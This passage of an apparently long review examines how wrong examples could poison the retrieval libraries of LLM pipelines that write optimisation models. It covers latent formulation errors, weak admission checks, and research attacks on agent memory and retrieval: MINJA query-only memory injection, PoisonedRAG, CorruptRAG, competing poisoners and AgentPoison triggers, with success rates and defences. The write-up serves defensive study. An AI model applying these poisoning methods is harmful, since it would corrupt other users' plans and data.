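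Other errors produce a plan that looks wrong to anyone who knows the business. A manager who asked for the most profitable week and got 10 pumps, no valves and 80 idle machine hours would surely ask why. Lian and colleagues give an example from retail. Their formulation tracks stock by the number of weeks until it expires, and includes a constraint that the shop starts with no old stock. Without that constraint, the solver can start with any amount of free stock, and the total cost comes out close to zero.

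The plan for 80 pumps is a borderline case. A foreman who knows that the machines can make 50 pumps a week would reject it immediately, but an analyst at head office might not. The solver's report wouldn't help the analyst, because the solver checks the plan against the constraint in the faulty formulation, and 160 is at least 100.

The remaining errors are silent. They include the plan for 10 pumps and 70 valves and the plan to make 50 units and buy 30. Both plans are feasible, and a competent person might have proposed either. To find the fault, a reader would have to know the better answer already or read the formulation line by line.

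Even when nobody has planted errors, silent ones can outnumber correct answers by a wide margin. On 190 retail problems, Lian and colleagues found that the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that returned a feasible plan 91.1% of the time and a correct optimum 0.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 72.1% feasible and 22.6% correct, but most of its feasible plans were still wrong. The researchers designed these problems to be hard, with many interacting constraints, so the gap would be smaller on simpler ones.

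Someone who finds a planted error could also take it for one of these ordinary mistakes. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that missing constraints make up 37.3% of the errors on NL4OPT and 20.0% of those on MAMO's complex problems, so one more would hardly suggest an attack. A reversed objective might attract more suspicion, because only 92 of the 6,292 outputs that Li and colleagues labelled had a faulty objective, compared with 571 that had a faulty constraint.

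People tend to notice an error sooner when it does more damage each week. Minimising profit costs the pump factory £1,500 in the first week, and the mistake is unlikely to last into a second. The reversed contract costs only £100 a week, but if nobody notices for 50 weeks, the factory loses £5,000.

### Which errors carry over to new problems

A stored example is useful because its structure fits other problems, although their numbers differ. Wang and colleagues describe separating structure from data as standard practice among professional modellers, who specify the variables, objective and constraints once and keep the data in a separate file. Li and Hai similarly treat each number in a written problem as a slot that could hold a different value, with a role given by the text, such as a capacity or a cost.

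This suggests that an error will carry over if it is still there after every number in the stored formulation is replaced with a letter. The machine limit becomes a₁x + a₂y ≤ b, and if someone has reversed the inequality sign, it stays reversed whatever the values of a₁, a₂ and b. A missing labour limit, a reversed objective and a reversed on/off link also remain. These errors are in the pattern, so they can affect any problem that shares it.

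Errors in a stored example's numbers mostly don't carry over to the new answer. Suppose someone changed the stored factory's machine hours from 90 to 120. The stored example would now have the wrong answer, but the pump factory's manager has written "100 machine hours" in the request, and a language model that followed the example's pattern would use 100. The change would matter only if the language model copied the 120. The solver would then return 40 pumps and 40 valves, for a reported £2,000, and the plan would need 20 more machine hours than the factory has.

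Some numbers, most notably M, don't appear in the user's request, so the language model has to choose a value and can take one from the stored example. If the stored problem had a demand of 40, an M of 50 would be correct there, but copying it into a problem with a demand of 80 would produce the £350 plan. So even a correct example can cause harm if the language model copies the number and not the reasoning behind it. An example that set M equal to total demand would be safer to imitate, because the rule adjusts to the new problem. However, a wrong rule for M would be an error in the pattern and would also carry over.

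Unit conversion factors are also part of the copied pattern. If a stored example multiplies by 60 where it should divide, the mistake applies to every problem that gives times in minutes and capacity in hours. It might well be noticeable, though, because the converted value would be wrong by a factor of 3,600.

Other errors carry over only within one kind of problem. In the retail formulation that Lian and colleagues use, stock counts down from its full shelf life to its last week. If a copied constraint counts up instead, the stock never expires, and a shop selling fresh food gets a plan that ignores spoilage. They also mention substitution, where a shop can use premium stock to meet demand for the basic product but not the other way round. In pilot tests, four leading language models got this direction wrong about 35% of the time. A stored example with the direction reversed could affect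 any retail problem with substitution, but it would not affect a factory's planning of pumps and valves.

The user's own words may stop a language model from copying an error, as with the workshop's board limit. The pump factory's request would plainly contradict a reversed objective or machine limit. But the manager with 80 units to supply would mention the fixed cost, the two unit costs and the demand, and would have no reason to mention z or its on/off link to q. Someone checking the finished formulation against that request, sentence by sentence, would find nothing to compare with the link.

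## How could a wrong example get into the library?

A wrong example could come from a public dataset, from a language model that invented the problem, from a colleague or customer, or from the pipeline's own past work. Different people have access to each route. Many systems have an admission check, a test that an example must pass before it enters the library, but some of these checks are much weaker than others.

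### What an admission check establishes

The weakest check is whether the code runs. Roy's library used little more than this check, which a script with a missing constraint would pass. A better check solves the stored problem and compares the result with a reference optimum.

Suppose somebody submits the pump factory as a new example, and the library's owner already knows that the best profit is £1,800. The check would reject a version that reverses the objective, the contract or the machine limit, or omits the labour limit, because each of these changes gives a different profit.

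The check would accept a version with no contract constraint, because leaving it out doesn't change the answer when the contract is for only 10 pumps. A make-or-buy example with M wrongly set to 50 would pass if its fixed cost were £300 but fail if it were £100. Whether a faulty pattern passes can therefore depend on the numbers stored with it, and the person who writes an example usually chooses those numbers.

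The comparison also depends on where the reference optimum comes from. If a contributor submits the pump factory with the machine limit reversed and records the best profit as £2,400, the formulation and the answer agree, so the example passes the check. If the reference answer is wrong because of an honest mistake, the check rejects the correct formulation and accepts any faulty one that produces the same wrong number.

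Neither check shows that the formulation is correct. To confirm that, someone has to compare each part of it with the problem description, or solve it again with numbers chosen so that every constraint affects the solution.

### Public datasets and generated problems

People who build libraries often start with problems that others have published, as both Roy and Shi's team did. To plant an example this way, an attacker would have to publish a dataset that others adopt, or get a change accepted into an existing one. They wouldn't need access to the target company, but they couldn't be sure that it would ever use the data. Only the dataset's maintainers and whoever builds the library check the examples.

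Those checks miss many errors even when nobody is attacking. *OPTIMIND* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three of the hardest public benchmarks for optimisation modelling: IndustryOR, MAMO's complex problems and OptMATH. It found that 30–60% of the test problems were incorrect, although other researchers had already tried to clean these benchmarks. Correcting them took a team of professors and doctoral students more than a month. After the corrections, the same language model's average score rose from 40–60% to 70–90%. *OPTIMIND* also cites a 2025 survey by Xiao and colleagues, which found error rates of up to 30–50% in such benchmarks.

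Chen and colleagues count a problem as incorrect if its description is ambiguous, its data are incomplete or its rounding is inconsistent, so these figures don't mean that half of all published formulations are wrong. A missing price, for example, makes a problem useless as a test but doesn't lead a model to reverse a constraint.

The training sets that accompany some benchmarks are more like an example library, because they contain worked solutions. Chen and colleagues cleaned two of these sets, OR-Instruct (which accompanies IndustryOR) and OptMATH. Older language models wrote many of the solutions, GPT-4 in OR-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 in OptMATH. The team had a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, solve each problem 64 times with hints about common mistakes, and took the most frequent answer. That answer differed from the original in 602 of 2,700 cases for OR-Instruct and 577 of 2,600 for OptMATH,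 or 22% of each. Some of the new answers may be wrong, but even if a third of the changes were mistakes, about one original answer in seven would still be wrong.

To tamper with generated problems, an attacker would have to change the generating model's instructions, the problems it starts from or the finished files, which usually requires access to the builder's project. The starting problems may be the most sensitive of these. *AlphaOPT* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2025) observes that many benchmarks derive from a small set of seed problems, so an error in one seed could reappear in many problems derived from it.

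Chen and colleagues also ran a training experiment that happens to test admission by reference optimum. In one version of the training data, they kept a newly generated solution to each problem only if it matched the original answer, even where that answer might be wrong. In another, they used their cleaned data. The model trained on the first version scored 67.8% on MAMO's complex problems, and the one trained on cleaned data scored 74.4%. The gap was 1.5 points on IndustryOR and zero on OptMATH. The cleaning also repaired some of the questions, so wrong answers may not explain the whole difference. The result also may not carry over to retrieval, because retrieved examples don't change a model's weights as training does. Still, it suggests that selecting solutions by matching them to unreliable answers can reduce accuracy.

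### Colleagues and customers

Inside a company, its own modelling experts are most likely to write the examples. The 96 reference problems in Liang and colleagues' library came from the team's experts. An attacker would need to be one of these experts or take over an account with editing rights. The natural check is review by a colleague, which is realistic for 96 problems but much less so for thousands.

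Contributions from customers carry a risk even when everyone is honest. Chen and colleagues note that some inventory problems allow backorders, which let a company deliver late, and others don't. A correct formulation from a customer who accepts late delivery would be a bad example for one who doesn't. Checking the stored problem alone wouldn't reveal this, because the formulation is correct for the customer who contributed it.

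Customers and planners may also influence a formulation without writing one. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns from users who override its plans. TACIT has no example library, but it shows how much a person might change just by correcting a plan. It repairs a single formulation that a company already uses, so a wrong correction would affect every later plan made with that formulation.

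In the team's illustration, a manufacturer makes x motors and y machines, and every machine needs one motor. The formulation omits that requirement:

```
maximise     2x + 5y
subject to   2x + 3y ≤ 10    (production capacity)
              x +  y ≤ 4     (handling)
              x, y whole numbers, at least 0
```

The solver proposes three machines and no motors. The user changes this to two of each, which is the best plan once x ≥ y is in force. TACIT has to work out the missing rule from corrections like this one. Language models suggest new constraints and variables, and optimisation methods fit the numbers in them. The system then tests each candidate formulation against the past cases. Let g be the relative amount by which a plan falls short of the best plan under the candidate, with g set to 1 if the candidate forbids the plan. The candidate explains a correction if

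g(corrected plan) ≤ Δ and g(rejected plan) ≥ g(corrected plan) + δ,

where Δ and δ are small tolerances. In other words, the user's plan must be nearly the best available, and the rejected plan must be worse.

Several rules can pass this test. A limit of two machines, y ≤ 2, explains the correction as well as x ≥ y does. The two rules give different answers only with other numbers. If both capacities double, the true rule leads to four motors and four machines, worth 28, while the false one leads to six motors and two machines, worth 22. This is another latent error, and again the numbers in the past cases determine whether the check can catch it.

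Bouscary and colleagues' results suggest how often this happens. They tested TACIT on 38 faulty formulations, with 128 past cases to learn from and 256 new ones for the test. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 57.4% of runs explained every past case, but only 45.3% gave near-optimal plans on all the new ones. So at least 12% of runs passed the check with a formulation that then failed to give a near-optimal plan on at least one new case. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, the figures were much closer, at 66.3% and 64.2%. The paper's headline figure of 78.9% is higher because it counts a formulation as repaired if at least one of five runs succeeded.

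A dishonest user could probably do more damage than these figures indicate. TACIT first removes every constraint that a corrected plan violates, then searches only for constraints that permit all the corrected plans. This is sensible if users override plans only for good reasons. But if someone overrode a plan so that it exceeded a real limit on machine hours, TACIT would remove that limit. The language model does receive the removed constraints and may suggest a looser version. Bouscary and colleagues tested imperfect corrections that fell up to 5% short of the best plan, and the share of successful runs dropped by 4.8 percentage points. Those corrections were honest approximations, so they are weak evidence about a user who wants to remove a limit.

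### Libraries that grow from their own runs

AlphaOPT writes its own library of short lessons, which Kong and colleagues call insights. Each insight has labels for its type of problem, a condition for when it applies, an explanation, and an example in mathematics or code. One label covers fixed charges, such as when a company can offer a service only if it opens a facility.

The system works through training problems whose optimal values are known. If a program doesn't produce the known value, the system tries again with its earlier failures in the prompt until one does. A language model then writes an insight based on the successful program.

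The insight has to pass two tests before AlphaOPT stores it. First, the system adds the insight to a copy of the library and checks that a search for the original problem finds it. The system then solves that problem again with the insight in the prompt, and the new program must reach the known optimum. If the insight fails either test, the language model can rewrite it a limited number of times. When a new insight overlaps with an old one, the system may merge them, and it tests the merged version on all the problems the two insights came from.

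These tests show that an insight is useful for the problem that produced it, but the evidence that it is correct is still a matching value, often for one set of numbers. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong program could reach the right value, so they compared the successful programs with reference solutions. They found three such cases (0.8%), all with minor mistakes in a variable's type that didn't affect the result.

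That is far below the rate of up to 31.1% in *OptArgus*, though the *OptArgus* figure includes redundant variables. Kong and colleagues also left out training problems that other researchers had labelled erroneous, because their method is sensitive to mistakes in the data. Both figures describe accidental errors, so neither gives the pass rate for errors that someone chose because they leave the answer unchanged.

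AlphaOPT reviews its insights after admission as well. For each one, it sorts the related training problems into those where the insight helped, those where it misled the model, and those where it would have helped but the search missed it. A language model then proposes new wordings of the insight's condition, and the system scores each wording by

p = (helpful uses kept + misleading uses prevented + missed uses recovered) / all related problems.

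Suppose an insight helped with six problems, misled the model on three, and would have helped with one more. The original condition scores 6/10. A new condition keeps five of the helpful uses, prevents all three misleading ones and recovers the missed one. It scores 9/10, so AlphaOPT adopts it.

This step corrects when an insight applies, but not what it recommends. An insight that left out contract constraints would help when the contract was small and mislead when it was large. AlphaOPT would look for a better description of the problems the insight suits. The right response would be to fix or delete the insight, which a person could do because the entries are readable.

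In *OPTSKILLS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the library holds longer entries called skills. Each skill sets out a procedure for one type of problem, followed by a list of common pitfalls. To write a skill, the OptSkills system groups problems by mathematical structure and tries several solvers on each one. Attempts that match the known answer count as successes and supply the procedure, while the rest supply the pitfalls. The system can later refine a skill with evidence from a new problem or add a skill for a new type. One problem is enough to create a new skill if at least one attempt matches the known answer.

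If a reference answer is wrong, a correct attempt would count as a failure, and the language model might list good practice as a pitfall. An incorrect attempt that reached the same wrong number would become part of the recommended procedure. Yang and colleagues took their 300 training problems from the OptMATH training set, and when Chen and colleagues cleaned that set, they changed 22% of the answers they kept. At the same rate, about 67 of the 300 would have doubtful answers. Grouping should soften the effect, since most skills in the initial library draw on several problems, but it wouldn't protect a skill based on only one.

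In both systems, only people who control the training problems and their answers can influence the library. Users who ask for plans can't add anything in Yang and colleagues' tests, because OptSkills freezes its library before testing begins. If a company wanted its library to keep growing in daily use, the system would need a sign of success other than a known optimal value, because nobody knows that value in advance for a new planning problem. It could store every problem for which the solver reports an optimal solution, or every plan that the user accepts.

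### Planting a record through ordinary queries

Some assistants outside optimisation already save past queries with the reasoning that answered them, and retrieve similar records as examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user can exploit this with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send queries and read the answers, but can't edit the memory directly or alter anyone else's queries. The main assumption is that all users share one memory.

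The attacker picks a term, such as one patient's ID number, and tries to make later questions about that patient return another patient's data. The attacker's queries contain a false premise, which leads the agent to write faulty reasoning itself and save it as a record of its own work. When somebody later asks about the same patient, the retriever finds the record and the model follows its reasoning.

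Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three agents, using nine pairs of original and substitute terms in each setting. For each pair, they sent 10 or 15 attack queries, mixed at random with 30 or 50 harmless ones. The injection rate is the share of attack queries for which the agent produced the faulty reasoning, and the attack success rate is the share of later queries about the chosen term for which it did so.

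| Agent and task | Which runs it stores | Injection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patient IDs (GPT-4) | All | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, medications (GPT-4) | All | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shopping (GPT-4) | Those the user finds satisfactory | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping (GPT-4o) | Those the user finds satisfactory | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (GPT-4 and GPT-4o, same averages) | All | 100% | 68.9% |

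On average, 98.2% of injections and 76.8% of attacks succeeded. The shopping agent stores a run only if the user is satisfied, which is a kind of admission check, but its injection rates were still above 96%. The attacker was the user who judged the attack queries. An optimisation library that stored every plan its user accepted would have the same weakness.

Filtering the queries only partly worked. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of 135 attack queries about patient IDs but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. For web shopping, it flagged no harmless queries but caught only 53 of 135 attack queries.

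In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that these success rates depend on a nearly empty memory. They repeated the attack on a medical records agent, using a single pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack wording. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the memory started with six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for Llama.

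The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate also fell, from 100% to 27%. With Llama it stayed close to 100%, so the faulty records still entered the memory, but the model didn't follow them. Sunil and colleagues suggest it followed the correct examples instead.

Their attack was also much weaker than the original, using two attack queries per attempt where Dong and colleagues had used at least 10 per pair. Doubling the number to four made no significant difference, but their agent chose records by counting the character edits between two texts, a method they think favoured the correct records. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success fell from 69% to 31% for patient IDs, but only from 96% to 89% for medications, and hardly at all for web shopping. Both studies used older models,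 and neither involved optimisation problems.

Correct records seem to help most when they closely resemble the query and can fill some of the few places in the prompt that faulty ones would otherwise take. If that also holds for optimisation, a library with dozens of good furniture examples would be fairly hard to poison for furniture problems. An unusual problem type with only two or three examples would be easier to poison.

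Sunil and colleagues propose two defences. One screens the agent's input and output, combining keyword rules, a language model's judgement and checks on the generated code into a trust score. The other gives each memory record a trust score, lowers it as the record ages, and leaves low-scoring records out of the prompt. They found the threshold hard to set, because a strict one could block every new record and a lenient one let subtle attacks through. Part of the memory score comes from running the stored code again in isolation. That would add little in an optimisation library, because a program with a missing constraint still runs without errors.

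## How does this relate to other attacks on retrieval systems?

Planting a wrong example is a kind of corpus poisoning, which means adding texts to the collection a retrieval system searches in order to change the system's output. Researchers have mostly studied it in question answering, where the planted text supports a false answer to a factual question. Their results show how a planted text gets into a prompt and what can keep it out, but some of these results depend on conditions that wouldn't hold in a library of solved problems.

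### Meeting both conditions at once

PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, meets the retrieval and generation conditions with separate parts of each planted text. One part matches the target question so that the retriever selects the text, and the other supports the false answer. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever. In the white-box version, the attacker can read the retriever's parameters and use them to improve the match.

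The researchers planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five texts to answer it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the black-box version of the attack produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time with 2.7 million ordinary texts in the collection, and 95% of the time with 21 million Wikipedia passages. The size of the collection made little difference, presumably because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the question.

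Texts that met only one condition usually failed. Texts that just repeated the question took all five places but changed only 3% of the answers. Texts tuned to steer the model, but not to be retrieved, never reached the prompt and succeeded 2% of the time.

The result most relevant to example libraries came from plain false passages, with nothing added to help retrieval. On Natural Questions, these took about half of the places in the retrieved results and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. So a false text can sometimes match a query just by being about the right subject.

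### How the results have held up

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini answering the questions. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions items instead of 97%. The retriever selected the attack's texts as often as before, so the drop came from the generation condition. This was partly because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the false passages and often wrote unconvincing ones. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the success rate rose to 84%.

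The researchers then added either 5 or 30 correct texts to the collection for each targeted question. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

| | Original collection | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, correct answers | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box), attacker's answers | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box), correct answers | 27% | 65% | 89% |
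| CorruptRAG, attacker's answers | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, correct answers | 4% | 36% | 74% |

Five correct texts cut PoisonedRAG's success by more than four-fifths but only halved its retrieval score. The correct texts therefore seem to have both displaced some of the planted texts from the retrieved results and given the model something better to follow.

This probably overstates what a library's owner could achieve. Zhang and colleagues knew which questions the attacks would target, wrote correct texts for those questions, and began each text with the question so that it would match. An owner who doesn't know which problems an attacker will target can't do that.

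The attack success rate also understates the damage. With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG obtained the attacker's answer only 11% of the time, but correct answers still fell from 98% to 65%. In the other 24% of cases, the system gave neither the right answer nor the attacker's. A bad production plan causes a manager the same problem whether or not the attacker intended that particular mistake.

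CorruptRAG, the most resilient attack in the table, comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which limits the attacker to one planted text per query and tries to make that text effective by itself. This limit suits an example library, where an attacker may only be able to insert one bad record. However, the table doesn't appear to show the effect of a single text. The benchmark measures retrieval with F1, which combines precision (the share of retrieved texts that are planted) and recall (the share of planted texts that the system retrieves). If only one of five retrieved texts is planted, precision is 0.2 and F1 can't exceed 0.33. CorruptRAG's F1 on the original collection was 0.95, so the benchmark must have planted several texts per question.

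Texts planted by other attackers can also interfere with an attack. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoisonArena, a benchmark in which several attackers target the same question with different false answers. White-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 84% of the time alone but 12% against rivals. Its F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.18, which suggests that the rivals' texts had displaced most of its own from the prompt. The success rate of GASLITE, the strongest attack, fell from 87% to 58%.

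PoisonArena gives each attack i a strength θ_i, estimated from many simulated contests, so that the probability of i beating j is

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j).

GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG had almost the same success rate when each attacked alone, but GASLITE's strength is 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG's is 0.11, so GASLITE should win about 83% of the time when they compete directly. Another attack, AdvDecoding, succeeded less often alone than black-box PoisonedRAG (49% versus 74%) but beat it in direct competition.

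These contests are a poor guide to how well ordinary correct examples would protect a library, because every rival had also designed its texts to win. Errors in a formulation can also combine, unlike false answers to a factual question such as who a company's chief executive is, where the model can name only one person. If one poisoned example omits the pump factory's labour limit and another reverses its contract, the model could copy both errors.

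### One question, many questions or a trigger

An attacker who doesn't know the exact question could try to plant a hub, a text that lies close to many queries. An earlier attack built hubs from meaningless strings of characters. When Zou and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, the hubs made up 99% of the retrieved texts but changed only 1% of the answers, because they contained no false information for the model to use.

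There is also a geometric limit on how widely one hub can reach. Take n queries whose embeddings all have length 1, and let ρ be the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. The point closest to all of them on average lies in the direction of their mean, and its average similarity to them is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which approaches √ρ as n grows. Suppose a company's furniture requests have an average similarity of 0.64 to one another. A hub among them could average 0.80. If requests from the whole company average only 0.25, the best possible hub would average about 0.50. A gate like Roy's, which drops examples scoring below 0.70, would then exclude it from most queries. The similarities here are invented, and real ones depend heavily on the embedding model.

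In an example library, a hub could be an ordinary problem with a broad description, such as maximising a factory's profit with limited resources. It would be readable and wouldn't look suspicious. But a more specific example would usually be closer to any particular request, so the broad one would mostly be selected when the library had nothing closer.

Other planted entries act only when the user's query contains a trigger, which is a particular word or phrase. AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) is one such attack. Two of its three targets, a driving agent and a medical-records agent, store past cases with their solutions and show similar ones to the language model, much as a modelling pipeline does. The third answers questions using passages from Wikipedia.

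AgentPoison's trigger shifts any query containing it into a part of the embedding space that ordinary queries don't occupy. The planted entries are there too, so the retriever selects them. Queries without the trigger retrieve normal entries. The agents' accuracy on those queries fell by less than one percentage point on average, so an owner who tested the system with ordinary requests would see almost no change.

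The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80% with fewer than 0.1% of entries poisoned, but both figures need some explanation. The paper measures three kinds of success:

- In 81.2% of tests, every example the agent retrieved was poisoned. This is the only average above 80%.
- When that happened, the agent took the attacker's chosen action 59.4% of the time.
- In 62.6% of all tests, the final harm occurred, such as a collision.

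The poisoning rate was below 0.1% for the driving agent (20 entries among 23,000) and the question-answering agent (4 among 10,000), and roughly 0.3% for the medical agent (2 among about 700).

Even the 62.6% may not all be due to the attack. In one experiment on the medical agent, the retrieved examples were all poisoned in 96.7% of cases, and the agent took the attacker's chosen action in 7.7% of those. That is about 7% of all cases, or 11% if the agent also took the action in every other case, but the recorded rate of final harm was 68.9%. Most of that harm must have had some other cause, perhaps the agent's ordinary mistakes. The main results don't include a rate of harm for agents that weren't attacked.

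The medical agent normally starts with four stored cases. Chen and colleagues enlarged its memory to 700 because almost every attack they compared had a high success rate with four. This suggests that very small example libraries may be especially vulnerable, though a person can read them in full.

A trigger is less useful to someone who wants to corrupt other people's plans, because those people's requests must contain it. It could be something they already write, such as a customer's name, just as MINJA used a patient's ID number. Adding correct texts also weakened this kind of attack in the question-answering benchmark. A version of AgentPoison that makes the system refuse to answer succeeded 99% of the time on Natural Questions, but only 5% after Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question.

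### What changes when the planted text is a formulation

PoisonedRAG needs a part that matches the question because the retriever processes the whole planted text, including the false claim. An example library often keeps the text used for matching separate from the content an attacker would falsify. In Roy's library, the retriever compares only the descriptions, so a planted example can have an accurate description. Checking the descriptions for unnatural text would not reveal it.

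Zhang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on a question-answering agent whose memory holds 10,000 pairs, each with a key used for search and a value that the model reads. They gave each planted pair a key that matched the target query and put the harmful text in the value. Attacks designed for ordinary document collections worked well after small changes.

Someone with editing rights could also change an existing example. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker can only add texts, so every correct text stays in the collection. Changing an example replaces correct content with wrong content, and that example may already be the best match for the requests the attacker is targeting.

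The second condition changes more. The model can compare a false answer with other retrieved texts or with what it learned in training, but a missing constraint gives it no claim to compare. Suppose the prompt contains a furniture factory formulation without a limit on materials and a bakery formulation with a limit on oven time. The two don't contradict each other, because some factories have all the materials they need. The model would have to compare the furniture formulation with its problem description to see that something was missing.

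The example also contains no instruction. In the benchmark, the white-box version of prompt injection, which does use instructions, succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions items, but on only 14% when five correct texts were available for each. Neither that result nor the results for false facts shows how readily a model would imitate a faulty pattern.

Success is also harder to measure. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, and people who checked the outputs by hand got similar figures. That test wouldn't work for a formulation, because a latent error, such as the pump factory's missing contract, can leave the answer unchanged. An experimenter would have to inspect the constraints, or change the problem's numbers until the error changed the answer.

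Finally, the attacker targets a class of problems rather than a single question. PoisonedRAG uses five texts per question, so attacking 100 questions takes 500 texts. A poisoned furniture example could affect every request about making furniture, even though the products and quantities differ. Question answering provides some evidence that a planted text can work despite such variation. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the target questions, texts written for the original wording still succeeded 87% of the time on Natural Questions, down from 97%, and 79% of the time on MS-MARCO, a collection based on Bing searches, down from 91%. But the reworded questions kept their meaning, while two furniture requests can need different constraints.

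### What could keep a poisoned example out of the prompt

A poisoned example is less likely to be retrieved when the library has more correct examples of the same kind of problem. If n examples, one of them poisoned, are equally close to a request and the retriever picks k of them at random, the chance that it picks the poisoned one is k/n. Suppose a pipeline retrieves three examples and the library has three correct furniture problems. Adding a poisoned fourth gives it a 75% chance of being retrieved, while poisoning one of the original three instead makes its retrieval certain. In a library with 30 furniture problems, either method gives a chance of about 10%.

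Real examples aren't equally close, and an attacker who knew how a company words its requests could write a description that always ranked first. But correct examples would probably still fill the other two places. In PoisonedRAG, attacks succeeded very often when most of the retrieved texts were planted, and less often when most were correct.

A rule that favours variety can weaken this protection. MIRROR's penalty for near-copies makes it harder for an attacker to fill every place, but it also penalises correct ones. If the search first picks a poisoned example about a pump factory, a correct version of the same example would score badly, and the second place might go to a bakery example that doesn't correct the error.

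Matching problems partly by their structure, as *COMPASS* does, could make an attacker's job harder or make no difference, depending on where the pipeline gets its information about structure. If a language model labels each stored problem by reading its description, a poisoned example with an accurate description still gets the right label, and the pipeline can retrieve it along with its wrong formulation. If the pipeline reads the stored formulation, the error can affect the match. A make-or-buy example without its on/off link has a structure that no sensible fixed-cost problem shares, so it might match such requests less well. The attacker would again face the conflict that Zou and colleagues described, in which a change that helps with one condition harms the other. A reversed inequality would be harder to exclude through structural matching, because the formulation would keep the same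 variables and the same number of constraints.

Even then, the user's wording influences which examples the pipeline retrieves. The new request has no formulation yet, so the pipeline has to infer its structure from that wording.

Relevance checks don't prevent poisoning, because a poisoned example can be highly relevant. Zou and colleagues tested their attack, PoisonedRAG, on two question-answering systems that assess retrieved texts before relying on them. Self-RAG uses a language model trained to judge when retrieved material is useful, and CRAG uses a separate model to rate it. The attack still succeeded 70–87% of the time. Roy's gate also checks only relevance, so it would have the same weakness.

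Such checks can limit how far an error spreads. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that remember facts about their users between conversations. An attacker hides text in a document, and an assistant that reads the document stores a false memory. To see where the memory would resurface, the researchers ran later conversations on related and unrelated subjects with six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main tests, a separate language model chose which memories to retrieve.

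| Stored memory and later conversation | False memory retrieved | Behaviour affected once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Preference or belief, related subject | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Preference or belief, unrelated subject | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Way of carrying out tasks, related subject | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Way of carrying out tasks, unrelated subject | 13–18% | 6–17% |

The ranges cover the six models, and the retrieval figures assume the assistant has already stored the memory. The language model that chose the memories nearly always retrieved the false ones for related subjects because it was good at recognising relevance.

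If example libraries behave similarly, a poisoned furniture problem would appear regularly in furniture requests and only occasionally in delivery routing. The memories about carrying out tasks are probably the closer comparison, because a stored formulation also shows the model how to do something. Pulipaka and colleagues found that, in all six models, the task memories reached unrelated conversations more than twice as often as the memories about preferences and beliefs.

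## Do language models copy errors from the examples they are shown?

Language models often copy errors from examples when they generate code. When researchers slipped insecure functions into a library of programming examples, showing a model one of these functions raised the share of insecure code it wrote by roughly 40 to 65 percentage points. No published experiment appears to have planted wrong formulations among an optimisation pipeline's examples and counted how often the model repeats them. Any estimate of the harm from poisoned examples in linear or mixed-integer programming therefore has to take its copying rate from related tasks.

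### Evidence from optimisation itself

Some optimisation studies measure what happens when poor guidance that nobody planted reaches the model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptiSkill*, describe a library of written modelling advice that grows while the system works. OptiSkill is a different system from OptSkills, described earlier. Normally, several problems must support new advice before it enters the library, and a rewritten entry must fix past failures without undoing past successes.

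In one experiment the team switched off these checks and added everything the language model proposed to the library. Average accuracy across eight benchmarks fell from 76.4% to 73.1% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 76.0% to 72.3% with DouBao-Seed-2.0. Both models scored slightly higher with a library that never changed (73.9% and 73.2%), so the unchecked additions removed the whole benefit of updating. About half of the drop comes from ComplexOR's 18 problems, and the loss on the other seven benchmarks averages about two points. Much of the unchecked advice was presumably sound, so these figures don't measure how much harm one bad entry does.

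A model does seem to have copied an error from one entry in the library. The entry concerned round trips, such as a van's route through several towns. A common way to stop the solver from returning several separate loops is to give each stop a number that must rise along the route, with the starting point exempt. The entry didn't mention the exemption. Without it, the numbers would have to keep rising all the way round and also return to their first value, which makes the formulation infeasible. OptiSkill later repaired the entry. The model in OptiSkill might have made the mistake anyway, though, because *OPTIMIND*, by Chen and colleagues, lists it among the recurring errors of gpt-oss-20b when it formulated training problems.

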